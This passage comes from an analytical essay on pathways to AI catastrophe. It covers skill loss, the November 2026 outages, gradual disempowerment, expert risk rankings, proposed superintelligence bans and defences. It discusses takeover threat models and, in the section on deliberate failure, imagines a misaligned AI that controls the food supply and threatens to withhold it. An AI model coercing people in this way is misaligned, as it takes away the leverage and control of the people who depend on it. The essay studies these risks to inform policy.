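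A civilisation also needs only enough skilled people to do each vital job and teach it to others. Suppose a country has a million engineers and 95% of them forget how to work without AI. The 50,000 who remember could each train five others in two years, making 300,000 capable engineers. If each of those then trained five more, there would be 1.8 million after four years. Average skill would have looked close to collapse at first, even though recovery was only a few years away. Park and colleagues found a milder version of this effect in their simulations, where people who delegated little kept the average from falling as far as the equations predicted.

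However, short studies cannot detect some of the ways institutions lose knowledge. In the 2000s, the US government wanted to make more Fogbank, a secret material in its nuclear warheads, and discovered that it no longer knew how. It had kept few records, and nearly all the staff who knew the process had retired or left without anyone replacing them. Rediscovering the process took years and tens of millions of dollars. No test of individual workers would have predicted this, because the knowledge was lost when people left, not because they forgot it. The government did recover the skill, but it had working factories, trained chemists and plenty of time.

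### The outages of November 2026

For a few days in November 2026, failures in a handful of systems disrupted daily life for a great many people. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, gave this account:

| Date | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| November 11 | Microsoft's email and workplace services, worldwide | A hidden defect in a network fix that the company began installing in the summer |
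| November 13 | The FAA's network, which stopped US departures for over four hours | A malfunction |
| November 16 | Transactions at JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| November 17 | Apple's App Store and music service | An internal update |
| November 17 | A classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) | Maintenance; an official blamed security patches |

The government and the companies found no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft specifically ruled out AI as the cause of its outage. Attackers did breach an unclassified CIA system, but that was a separate incident. So the outages are not evidence of an AI attack. They do show how many organisations can depend on one supplier or one network. The disruption even set off panic buying, according to Mathis (2026), in *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?*

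AI did play an indirect part in at least one outage. It had helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and organisations were hurrying to repair them. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did not come back up after the repairs, including at the NSA. Goldstein (2026), in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, recalled that as Chicago's chief information officer he used to let others try a new patch first, in case it broke something. He thinks attackers now move too fast for that. Goldstein also lists a disaster-recovery test among the causes of the outages, which suggests that companies may neglect their fallbacks partly because testing them can cause a failure.

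Aircraft were flying again the same day because the FAA still had people who could find and repair the fault. The disruption was a case of shared dependence without enfeeblement. Faults like this would be much more dangerous if only an AI system running on the broken network could diagnose them.

### Why AI might differ from electricity and writing

People already depend on technologies they could not quickly replace. A worldwide blackout that lasted a year would probably kill a large share of humanity, yet few people call electricity an existential threat. The fear that technology will erode people's skills is also old. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of a king who warns that writing will make people forgetful. People probably memorise less than they once did, but writing lets them know far more.

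Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, consider a similar objection about calculators. A calculator is reliable and replaces one narrow skill, whereas a language model makes mistakes and can replace reasoning, writing and judgement together. Someone who loses those abilities may be unable to tell whether the model is right. They also warn that if many organisations buy the same AI system, one flaw could disrupt them all.

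Their point about mistakes will weaken if AI becomes more reliable, but Park and colleagues would still worry, because in their model reliability is what lets skills fade. The point about breadth is stronger. People who stopped doing arithmetic by hand could spend the time on algebra. Park and colleagues added a second skill to their model and found that such a switch can raise total ability slightly, but only while AI is bad at the second skill, and that people lose both skills once AI is good at both.

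An even more important difference is who can carry out repairs. Grid companies keep some power stations that can start without outside electricity, and engineers who know how to use them to restart the rest. People depend on the grid for power, but they can still repair it themselves. With AI, they might also delegate the diagnosis, the repairs and the training of the next engineers. If the AI then failed, they would be as helpless as Forster's characters, who could not repair the Machine themselves when the Mending Apparatus broke.

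### What a permanent loss would require

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) treat severe disruption, failure to contain it and inability to recover from it as separate claims, since evidence for one does not establish the others. They add that survivors would not have to restore today's institutions or technology, only enough for a viable future. Delegating decisions to a system doesn't prove a permanent loss, since people may still be able to replace the system or take back its decisions.

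A breakdown would be permanent only if several things went wrong together. People would have to lose the skills that provide food, water and power, not only office skills. The failure would have to reach almost everywhere and last longer than the supplies. And either no group with the necessary skills could survive to teach the others, or written instructions would have to be useless to those who remained. Today hundreds of millions of people grow food with little machinery, and they would cope much better than Forster's city dwellers. A breakdown alone therefore looks very unlikely to cause extinction for now, though a world that had automated its farms for several generations would be more vulnerable to one.

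For people to become unable to manage without machines, AI would have to do nearly every essential job adequately. That would take something close to human-level AI, not superintelligence. But machines that could run farms, factories and power stations without people could probably also repair most of their own faults. They would be hard to knock out all at once if they came from rival companies and ran on separate computers. The AI that made people most dependent might therefore be the least likely to stop by accident.

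Deliberate failure is harder to rule out. An enemy would gain far more from attacking a country's AI if nobody there could work without it. A misaligned AI that ran the food supply could also threaten to stop working. It would not have to be smarter than the people it threatened, as long as they could not start producing their own food before their stores ran out.

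## Could people lose control without any machine seizing it?

People could lose control of their future even if they kept all their skills, owned machines that never broke down, and faced no attack or threat. They would have less influence each year because AI had taken over the work and decisions that once gave them influence. Researchers call this gradual disempowerment, and CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* introduced it to a general audience under that name in October 2026.

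Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make the case in six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly serve people's interests, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and shopping, and partly because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
3. As AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
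4. The systems already reward some things that harm people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Economy, state and culture affect one another, so drift in one makes drift in the others worse.
6. If they all drift together, people may end up unable to command resources or influence events, or even to keep themselves alive.

The argument depends most on the second claim. A government that mistreats its nurses risks a strike, and a company that cheats its engineers may lose them to a rival. Workers have this influence even if they never vote or protest. People easily overlook it because it has existed in every society.

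The fourth claim doesn't require AI to have goals of its own. Suppose a company makes money from an addictive app. Some of its designers may refuse to make the app more addictive, or tell a newspaper about it. An AI that did exactly what the company asked would do neither.

### Economy, state and culture

In the United States, workers receive about 60% of GDP, the total value of what the economy produces, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. These figures overlap because the first measures income and the second measures spending. Companies focus so much on people because people do most of the work and buy most of the output.

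If AI did the work, wages would fall, and most people would have less to spend. Companies could replace the lost sales by selling to each other and to governments. For example, a mine can supply a chipmaker, which supplies a data centre, which runs the mine. Such an economy could grow quickly while producing very little that people want.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may grow richer but control a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. A toy example shows how the first could lead to the second. Suppose people own everything at the start and their wealth grows by 5% a year, while total wealth grows by 20% because companies that AI runs without effective human control reinvest nearly all their profits.

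| Years | People's wealth, compared with the start | Total wealth, compared with the start | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 10 | 1.6 | 6.2 | 26% |
| 20 | 2.7 | 38 | 7% |
| 30 | 4.3 | 237 | 2% |

After 30 years, people are more than four times as rich but own only 2% of all wealth. They could live very well if food stayed cheap. But the supply of land is fixed, and its price might rise as fast as total wealth. If people needed a tenth of all land to feed themselves, they could no longer afford that much by year 18. People who already owned land could keep it unless a state taxed it at its market value.

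States need people too, as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Charles I of England ruled without Parliament for 11 years while he could raise money in other ways, but recalled it in 1640 because he could not pay for a war against the Scots. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to give its citizens a say.

Culture has so far depended on human minds to create ideas and pass them on, so an idea that ruins everyone who adopts it usually loses followers. If AI systems wrote most songs, news and arguments, and other AI systems chose which ones people saw, ideas could spread without benefiting people. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete with people even as companions. People who spent most of their time with AI companions might find it harder to organise with each other.

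People might try to use one source of influence to protect another, for example by voting for a law that reserves some jobs for people. Companies that profit from AI could pay for a campaign against the law, AI might produce much of the media that voters see, and a government that relied on AI profits would lose revenue if the law passed. If it failed, the companies would have even more money to fight the next one. Kulveit and colleagues think that anyone who resists the pressure to replace people will eventually lose out to competitors who don't.

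But interdependence can also help people. Newspapers expose companies, courts overrule governments, and governments break up monopolies. The fifth claim is therefore true only if AI makes the economy, the state and culture drift in the same direction faster than they can correct one another.

### Owners, voters and advisers

One objection is that people would own the machines. The law already assigns nearly all property to people or to bodies they own or govern, so AI profits would go to human owners, whose share would not shrink as it does in the table. That could protect humanity as a whole without protecting most people. The richest tenth of American households own most of the country's stock, and most other people live mainly on wages. If wages disappeared, they would depend on the generosity of the owners or the state.

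Owners' security also depends on institutions continuing to respect their rights. In 1789, French nobles had legal title to great estates and feudal dues. Within five years they had lost the dues, and many had lost their land. Even if those rights are respected, a shareholder who cannot understand what a company is doing may have a right to its profits but little control over its plans.

People would also still have the vote, which could help them keep control. Norway's experience supports this view, since it remained a democracy after it became rich from oil. It had built its democratic institutions before the oil arrived, just as today's democracies built theirs before advanced AI. However, Norway still needed its citizens to teach, police and defend the country. A state that could replace all of these workers with AI would depend less on its people than any oil state ever has.

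A third objection is that loyal AI advisers would warn people and defend their interests. Grace and Young point out that people already use software that far outperforms them at particular tasks and makes many decisions for them without taking away their power. For example, a driver who follows a navigation app still chooses the destination.

Good advice to each person may lead to a bad result for everyone. Suppose there are 100 companies, and each would gain $10 million by replacing its human managers with AI. Each replacement also reduces human influence, which costs the owners of every company $0.2 million. Any one company gains $9.8 million by going ahead, so a loyal adviser would recommend it. But if all 100 go ahead, each ends up $10 million worse off, because the 100 replacements together cost it $20 million.

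David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* with Kulveit and others, told Robert Wiblin in an August 2025 interview that people could lose control even if every AI faithfully followed its operator's goals. He put the chance of "doom", meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70% to 80% by 2100. That chance depends partly on whether AI makes it easier or harder for people to cooperate. In the example, loyal advisers could help the owners negotiate a binding agreement to keep their human managers, which would leave every company better off, but the advisers could also help a company find a loophole in it. Nobody knows which effect would be stronger, so putting the chance as high as 70% seems overconfident.

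### Many small harms and one shock

Gradual disempowerment could happen while everything appeared to work. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a different slow pathway, in which many smaller harms from AI make society less resilient until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh calls this the accumulative hypothesis. She contrasts it with the decisive hypothesis, the sudden event caused by one extremely powerful system that most writers on existential risk imagine.

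Her example is set in 2040 and combines manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and loss of trust, economic instability, and violations of rights. Deepfakes have made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of wealth. Then a cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of information cannot agree on a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

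A calculation with made-up numbers shows why weaker resilience matters. Suppose a shock large enough to destroy a healthy society has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, and each halving of the minimum size makes a shock four times as likely. A healthy society then has about a 5% chance of collapse over 50 years. With shocks no more common than before, that chance rises to 18% if the society can withstand shocks only half as large, and to 55% if it can withstand only those a quarter as large.

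The two slow pathways differ from each other as much as from a sudden takeover:

| | Sudden takeover | Accumulated harms | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the danger | One misaligned superintelligence | Many AI systems, each doing limited damage | Many AI systems that do their jobs well |
| What happens to institutions | The machine takes control of them | They weaken and then collapse | They keep working but stop serving people |
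| What might make the loss permanent | The machine prevents recovery | Failures spread faster than people can repair them | People have too little influence left to reverse it |

Kasirzadeh's pathway requires less capable AI, because deepfakes, surveillance and cyberattacks don't require a machine that outthinks people. But it makes a weaker case that the harm would be permanent. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is far more connected, and she cites COVID-19, which quickly disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. But the world economy was larger in 2021 than before the pandemic, so COVID-19 is better evidence that a shock can spread worldwide than that people cannot recover from one. A global blackout would also shut down many of the AI systems that were causing the damage.

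In gradual disempowerment, by contrast, the cause keeps getting stronger. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people could remain numerous and prosperous and still be permanently disempowered, but only if they lost both their influence and any realistic means of regaining it. The second condition is hard to meet if people notice what is happening and fight it.

### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that people would resist losing control. He criticises both Kulveit and Kasirzadeh for technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own logic and society has to adapt. Both accounts include only feedback loops that increase the danger, but Jedlička also expects feedback loops that reduce it. For example, if AI destroyed jobs, the unemployed might win laws that slowed its use.

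People's beliefs about AI could matter as much as what it does. If enough customers think a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound. Similarly, if the public blames AI for layoffs, companies may face a backlash whether or not AI was the cause.

Jedlička also points to a history of organised resistance. English textile workers known as the Luddites smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike to demand rules on AI. Skilled professionals who lost their jobs to AI might organise more effectively than the Luddites. Jedlička imagines a conflict between a resistance movement and "AI-loyalists", whose income depends on AI.

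People could also become attached to AI itself. Jedlička cites a controlled study in which children formed strong bonds within days with robots that could not speak. Some people who grew up with such a companion might defend AI politically. Others might come to resent a machine that was always watching and giving instructions, since people often rebel when they feel something threatens their freedom.

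Countries would probably also respond differently. The European Union regulates markets and protects workers more than the United States does, and the Chinese Communist Party controls both companies and public debate. Early decisions can have lasting effects. Britain chose a standard railway gauge by law in 1846, and the Union's victory in the American Civil War helped a single gauge replace more than 20 others. Jedlička expects choices about AI, such as whether companies publish their models, to shape its future in the same way.

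Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which the expectation of superhuman AI changes society enough to redirect AI's development. This could happen before anyone built such a machine. A prediction that AI will leave people powerless might then lead society to prevent that outcome.

The criticism is convincing against any account in which everyone loses power without resisting, but less convincing as a reason to expect resistance to succeed. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and the looms stayed. Strikes work only if employers need the strikers. In 1981, more than 11,000 American air traffic controllers lost their jobs after refusing an order to return to work. The government could fire them because supervisors and military controllers could keep enough planes flying. If AI could replace almost anyone, most strikers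 would be in the same position. Resistance would therefore be most effective early, when people still had leverage but the danger was harder to see.

Revolution might not work either. Kulveit and colleagues, according to Jedlička, assume that security forces equipped with AI could hold off a revolt, and they compare people in the extreme case to "cattle in an industrial farm". Jedlička grants that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order and that some paths may still end in disempowerment.

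Differences between countries are a better reason for hope, because a single country that kept people in charge could prevent the loss from being global. Its economy would grow more slowly as a result. If it grew by 3% a year and its rivals' economies by 10%, their size relative to its own would increase about sevenfold in 30 years. But a country can survive for a long time with a much smaller economy than its rivals. North Korea has done so for decades beside a neighbour whose economy is dozens of times larger, although its own people have very little say. So Kulveit and colleagues may be right that competition puts countries that resist at a disadvantage, but it can take a long time to eliminate them.

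### What the labour market shows

If AI is starting to make people unnecessary, the first signs should appear in employment. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, examined payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026. They found no economy-wide loss of jobs. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 11% since November 2022, while employment in less exposed occupations had grown by about 10%. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the less exposed ones. A year earlier, the gap had been 15%.

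The gap came mainly from companies hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving or losing their jobs. The losses were concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks. Where AI mainly helped people do their work, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. The revised paper suggests this is because AI is good at applying knowledge that people have written down, but less good at what they learn through practice.

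In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that these patterns do not prove that AI caused them. The gap remains when they exclude technology companies or allow for rising interest rates and remote work. But it shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. Some of the trends also began before generative AI was widely used.

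French data show a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for France's central bank, the Banque de France, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* put the decline at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts were ending too, and total employment at companies that used AI heavily did not differ significantly from that at other companies. Companies may therefore be keeping their current staff and hiring fewer newcomers, which would slow young people's careers without reducing the number of people at work.

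The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concluded in June that studies could not yet determine AI's total effect on jobs, because companies had not been using it for long or very widely. Genre and Parpais, reporting on a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 companies, found that two-thirds of those with 20 or more employees were using generative AI in early 2026, mainly in support functions. These companies expected it to reduce employment moderately over the next three years.

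A fall in hiring could result from either gradual disempowerment or ordinary technological change. In 1800 roughly three-quarters of American workers were farmers, and now fewer than one in 50 are. Machines made most farm labour unnecessary, but people moved to work that machines could not do, and they kept their wages and their votes. A lasting fall in workers' share of GDP from its current 60%, with no new kinds of work to replace the lost jobs, would be much stronger evidence for the first step in the argument. It would not settle whether people had lost political influence too.

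### How capable would AI have to be?

Most of the farmers found other work because machines were good at only a few things. For gradual disempowerment to happen in full, AI would have to match or beat people at nearly all work, including physical work and most of government. If repairing power lines still required people, line workers could bring the economy to a halt. Humanity would then still have much of its influence, even if most people had already lost most of theirs.

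AI wouldn't need to be brilliant, or to plot against anyone, to make wages too low to live on. Millions of systems, each about as able as a skilled worker, could do it if they were cheap enough. If a machine can do someone's daily work for $2, an employer has little reason to pay a person much more than that.

The process might begin even before AI can work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first compete with teams of people and AI. For example, the lawyers at one firm might sign whatever the AI drafts. If that made the firm faster and cheaper than its rivals, the rivals might have to copy it, and the AI's judgement would gradually replace the lawyers' even though no lawyer had lost a job. For now, though, clients could still switch to a firm that worked differently, and lawyers could go back to writing their own drafts.

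Reversing the change would be much harder if AI were far better than people. Suppose AI raised output by 20% above what people could produce alone. A country that put people back in charge of everything would lose a sixth of its income, which would be painful but possible. If AI had raised output twentyfold, the country would lose 95%, and its rivals might not follow its example.

This pathway is therefore only partly independent of superior intelligence. It requires AI systems that can replace people almost everywhere, but not a superintelligence that schemes against people or a single machine that outthinks them. Yet millions of those systems working quickly together might amount to what Bostrom called a collective superintelligence. AI that merely matched people could displace them, but they would have a much better chance of regaining control than if it had far surpassed them.

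## Which pathway should policy guard against first?

Governments have limited money and attention, so they must choose which of these pathways to block first. One way is to ask experts, as Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) did in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and each had worked in a relevant job for at least two years or made at least three substantial research contributions. The study ran three rounds of questions between September and November 2025, and 214 experts finished them all.

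Each expert rated only the risks they knew well, from a list of 24. They divided 100 points among five levels of harm to show how likely each level was by 2030. They did this twice, first assuming that nobody took any new measures and then assuming that governments and companies made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The average chances of catastrophic harm for five of the risks were:

| Risk | No new measures | With pragmatic measures |
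|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentrated power | 18% | 11% |
| Misaligned AI | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Overreliance on AI ranked only 20th by severity, but eighth when all the experts picked the three risks that worried them most.

The ranking of dangerous capabilities above concentrated power means little, because their 95% confidence intervals overlap (16.9% to 26.4% and 12.1% to 24.8%). "Dangerous capabilities" is also not a separate pathway, since it covers abilities such as hacking, deception and AI research, which could cause harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. Two experts could both rate it highly but disagree about who or what would cause the harm.

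The threshold for "catastrophic" was also much lower than an existential catastrophe. It required only a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, which is less than a thousandth of the world's yearly output. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced probability estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for the period to 2030.

The ranking could reverse if we count only existential catastrophes. Nobody knows what fraction of catastrophes would be existential, but suppose it is one in 10,000 for those from weapons and cyberattacks and one in 100 for those from misaligned AI. With pragmatic measures in place, weapons and cyberattacks would then carry a 0.0012% chance of an existential catastrophe, and misaligned AI would carry a 0.09% chance, which is 75 times as high.

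The five-year horizon makes slow pathways such as enfeeblement look less serious than they might be over a century. Specialists also tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do, and those who worry most may be the most likely to answer a survey about risk. This panel answered before the hacking incidents and mathematical breakthroughs of 2026.

The experts expected pragmatic measures to cut the risk from competition by more than half, but the risk from concentrated power by only about two-fifths. One explained that the companies developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. But Saeri and colleagues didn't ask which measures would work, and each expert may have imagined a different set.

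### Banning superintelligence

If superior intelligence is the threat, the obvious policy is not to build it. In the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, Hinton, Bengio and others called for a ban until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The following March, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quoted those words in a draft bill to halt construction of AI data centres. Miotti (2026) points out in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that the call for a ban has support from both left and right. Its backers include Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

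Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, thinks countries could enforce a treaty because so few companies can make the necessary hardware. TSMC in Taiwan produces nearly all the most advanced AI chips, using machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. The largest data centres use as much power as small cities and are visible from space. But Miotti warns that better algorithms and more efficient chips could make secret development possible within a few years.

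A treaty also needs a definition that inspectors can check. Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose limiting the computing power that anyone may use to train a model, with inspectors tracking chips to verify compliance. A fixed limit becomes weaker as methods improve. If the limit were a hundredth of the computing power that a superintelligence would need today, and better methods cut that need to a third every year, someone could train a superintelligence within the limit in a little over four years. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence. They admit that new methods could still undermine the agreement, and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

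Enforcement could itself be dangerous. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the agreement, states could impose sanctions on a country developing superintelligence and, as a last resort, carry out narrow cyber or military attacks on the facilities. If that country had nuclear weapons, such an attack might start the kind of war the agreement was supposed to make less likely.

A race to superintelligence would be dangerous too. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn the United States that a rival might win, that fear of losing might provoke a war, and that both sides might lose control to the AI. They think China does not yet appear determined to race. If they are right, this weakens the common objection that a country that held back would let a rival take the lead.

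Miotti compares a ban on superintelligence to nuclear non-proliferation and notes that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But India, Pakistan and North Korea have tested nuclear weapons since the main treaty took effect in 1970. The world has survived those failures, whereas a single failure of a superintelligence ban might be fatal if MIRI is right about what would follow.

### How much should a ban cover?

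In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in the United States. The ban would be permanent, unlike the one in the 2025 statement, according to Sanders' office in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules.

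*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar issued before the text of the bill, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first is AI that can "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, which would include human-level AI, and the second is AI that can plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", however intelligent it is. Individuals who broke the proposed law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

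The bill would also outlaw any system with a "precursor" trait, one that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the first of six listed traits is the ability to automate or greatly speed up AI research. The sponsors had said that existing models could automate such research, so by their own account the bill would ban AI that people use today. In November Casar suggested a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI. Reason notes that the original bill uses this term only once and doesn't define it.

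A ban like the bill's has to cover more than superintelligence itself, because inspectors who waited for a finished superintelligence might be too late to stop it. People who think that only superintelligence is dangerous will see this breadth as a defect, but speed limits also apply to many drivers who would not have crashed. For people who fear human-level AI, the breadth is an advantage, because a ban on anything that matched people across most tasks would block the main routes to gradual disempowerment as well as to takeover. It would also give up many of the benefits of AI.

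### Testing for dangerous capabilities

If particular capabilities are the threat, developers can test for them. Under a typical safety framework, a company names a dangerous ability in advance, tests its models for it, and promises stronger safeguards once a model crosses a threshold. Common examples are hacking and help with biological weapons, but a threshold can also apply to AI research. In a securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Days earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed.

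A threshold that takes expectations into account gives more warning than one that a model must visibly cross, but it slows nothing down unless the company has committed to a particular response. Saeri and colleagues explain that voluntary commitments may be weak because a developer that slows down bears the whole burden but shares the benefit with everyone. The experts gave general-purpose AI developers and governments most of the responsibility for reducing the risks. Saeri and colleagues fear that the two could fail together, because competition gives developers a reason to press governments for weaker rules.

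Governments have also responded to particular capabilities. According to Miotti, Mythos's hacking ability led the Trump administration to set up voluntary reviews of models before their release. The administration then used export controls to bar foreigners from Mythos and its public version, Fable 5, which forced Anthropic to disable both models for everyone.

A test can easily miss a rare success. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of completing a dangerous task on each attempt. A test of 20 attempts would see no successes 82% of the time, but a criminal who made 500 attempts would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Testers can run more trials, but they cannot test for abilities nobody has foreseen.

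### Stronger defences

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue for putting more effort into society's defences than into restricting AI models, because a model often lacks the context needed to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A persuasive email, for example, could be for marketing or fraud. They therefore favour email filters and other protections where the message arrives.

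Luuk also recommends limits that do not depend on how intelligent a system is. Organisations can give each AI only the permissions it needs, split important decisions between different people, and keep dangerous knowledge secret. Luuk suggests adding a physical step to purely digital systems, where an AI can act very fast. A government could also look for weapons and control systems that an AI could easily seize, without first deciding whether superintelligence is possible.

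Nielsen favours speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, an approach called differential technological development. For example, companies that make DNA to order could screen requests for dangerous sequences. Nielsen expects such work to pay less and carry less prestige than building AI, so the market will supply too little of it. Governments could fund more of it, starting with information, finance and national security, the sectors that Saeri's experts rated most vulnerable.

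Good defences help against many pathways. For example, a hospital needs its backup generator whether criminals, a software fault or a hostile AI caused the blackout. Defences are weakest against an intelligent opponent that can look for gaps. A second power line protects a hospital from most storms, but an attacker who knows about both lines can cut them.

### Keeping people capable and influential

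If dependence is the threat, people need to keep the skills and equipment to manage without AI. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a country will have to switch off the AI that runs its power grid. If trained staff would cut the cost of switching it off from $100 billion to $1 billion, they are worth an average of $990 million a year. The grid company might still dismiss them, because it pays their wages while its customers bear most of the cost of a blackout. Regulators could require it to keep the staff and practise running the grid by hand.

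Skills alone would not prevent gradual disempowerment, since people can remain capable and still lose their influence. Saeri and colleagues argue that technical safeguards inside a model cannot solve this problem, because it arises from markets and the distribution of wealth. They point instead to competition policy, labour protections and better governance. These measures are easier to adopt while employers and governments still need people's work.

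### Where the measures conflict

Each measure leaves some pathways open, and a few could make other dangers worse:

| Measure | Helps most against | Leaves open or may worsen |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | Takeover by a superintelligence, and weapons only it could invent | Misuse of existing AI; war over enforcement |
| Capability tests and restricted access | Misuse by the public | Unforeseen abilities; domination by those who keep access |
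| Alignment research | Takeover | Misuse by whoever controls the AI; gradual disempowerment |
| Stronger defences | Cyberattacks, accidents and some misuse | Attacks that nobody has thought of |
| Human skills and fallbacks | Enfeeblement | Misuse; loss of political influence |

Restricting access to a dangerous model creates the most direct conflict between preventing terrorism and preventing domination. It makes the model harder for terrorists to use, but gives the few organisations that still have access an advantage over everyone else. Releasing the model widely spreads that power, including to terrorists. Independent auditors and access for several rival institutions could reduce the danger of domination, though each additional holder gives thieves another place to steal the model from.

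Nielsen objects that alignment work speeds up AI development by making AI easier to sell, and that it does nothing to make the world safer from technologies a superintelligence might discover. The force of the first objection depends on how much the research reduces risk and how much preparation time is lost. Suppose alignment research cuts the risk of takeover from 20% to 10% but brings superintelligence forward by two years. If each year of preparation would have reduced total risk by one percentage point, the research still lowers it by eight points overall. It would do more harm than good only if each lost year would have reduced risk by more than five points. The second objection holds even if alignment research succeeds completely, and the danger of gradual disempowerment also remains.

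Using AI to strengthen defences can increase dependence on it. Narayanan and Kapoor want defenders to use AI too, and a company that lets AI find and repair all its software flaws will probably be harder to hack. But after a few years its staff may be unable to do this work themselves. Some of the November outages followed hurried repairs of flaws that AI had helped to find, which suggests that defenders can also move too fast.

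### Does talk of superintelligence distract from present harms?

Many critics think governments should worry less about superintelligence and more about harms that AI already causes. Swoboda and colleagues collect several versions of this argument. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch would focus on misinformation, biased systems and the loss of privacy. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru sees warnings of extinction as a distraction spread by people who are investing heavily in AI. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued that such warnings help technology companies by encouraging an AI race between nations and weakening calls for regulation.

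Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument in two steps. First, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- It lets technology executives dominate debates about policy while they argue for self-regulation.
- It lets companies turn public discussion towards future risks.
- It leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

Second, these effects distract people from the real harms of current AI.

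They find little evidence for the first effect. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, but they think ChatGPT's success explains both the investment and the growing fear. More investment could also pay for work on present harms. On the second effect, they note that academics, politicians and civil society groups signed a well-known 2023 statement on extinction risk alongside the executives.

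Critics have a stronger argument about the AI race. Rendall and colleagues report that in 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build human-level AI before China does. People who say that superintelligence would give its owner control of the world may make some governments want it. This shows that such talk can increase the danger, but it doesn't show that the talk draws attention away from present harms.

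The experts in Saeri's study were concerned about several dangers. When they chose their three greatest concerns, 22.1% included disinformation and influence campaigns, and 21.6% included dangerous capabilities. This is weak evidence that legislators can also attend to several dangers, because they have time to debate only so many bills. But they don't have to neglect one kind of harm to address the other when a single measure covers both. For example, requiring developers to report serious incidents would help people harmed by today's systems and give early warning of more dangerous ones.

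Even if concern about existential risk does distract from AI's present harms, that would not show that the risk is small. A town may be wrong to neglect its potholes while it argues about a dam, but the dam could still be unsafe.

### Choosing under uncertainty

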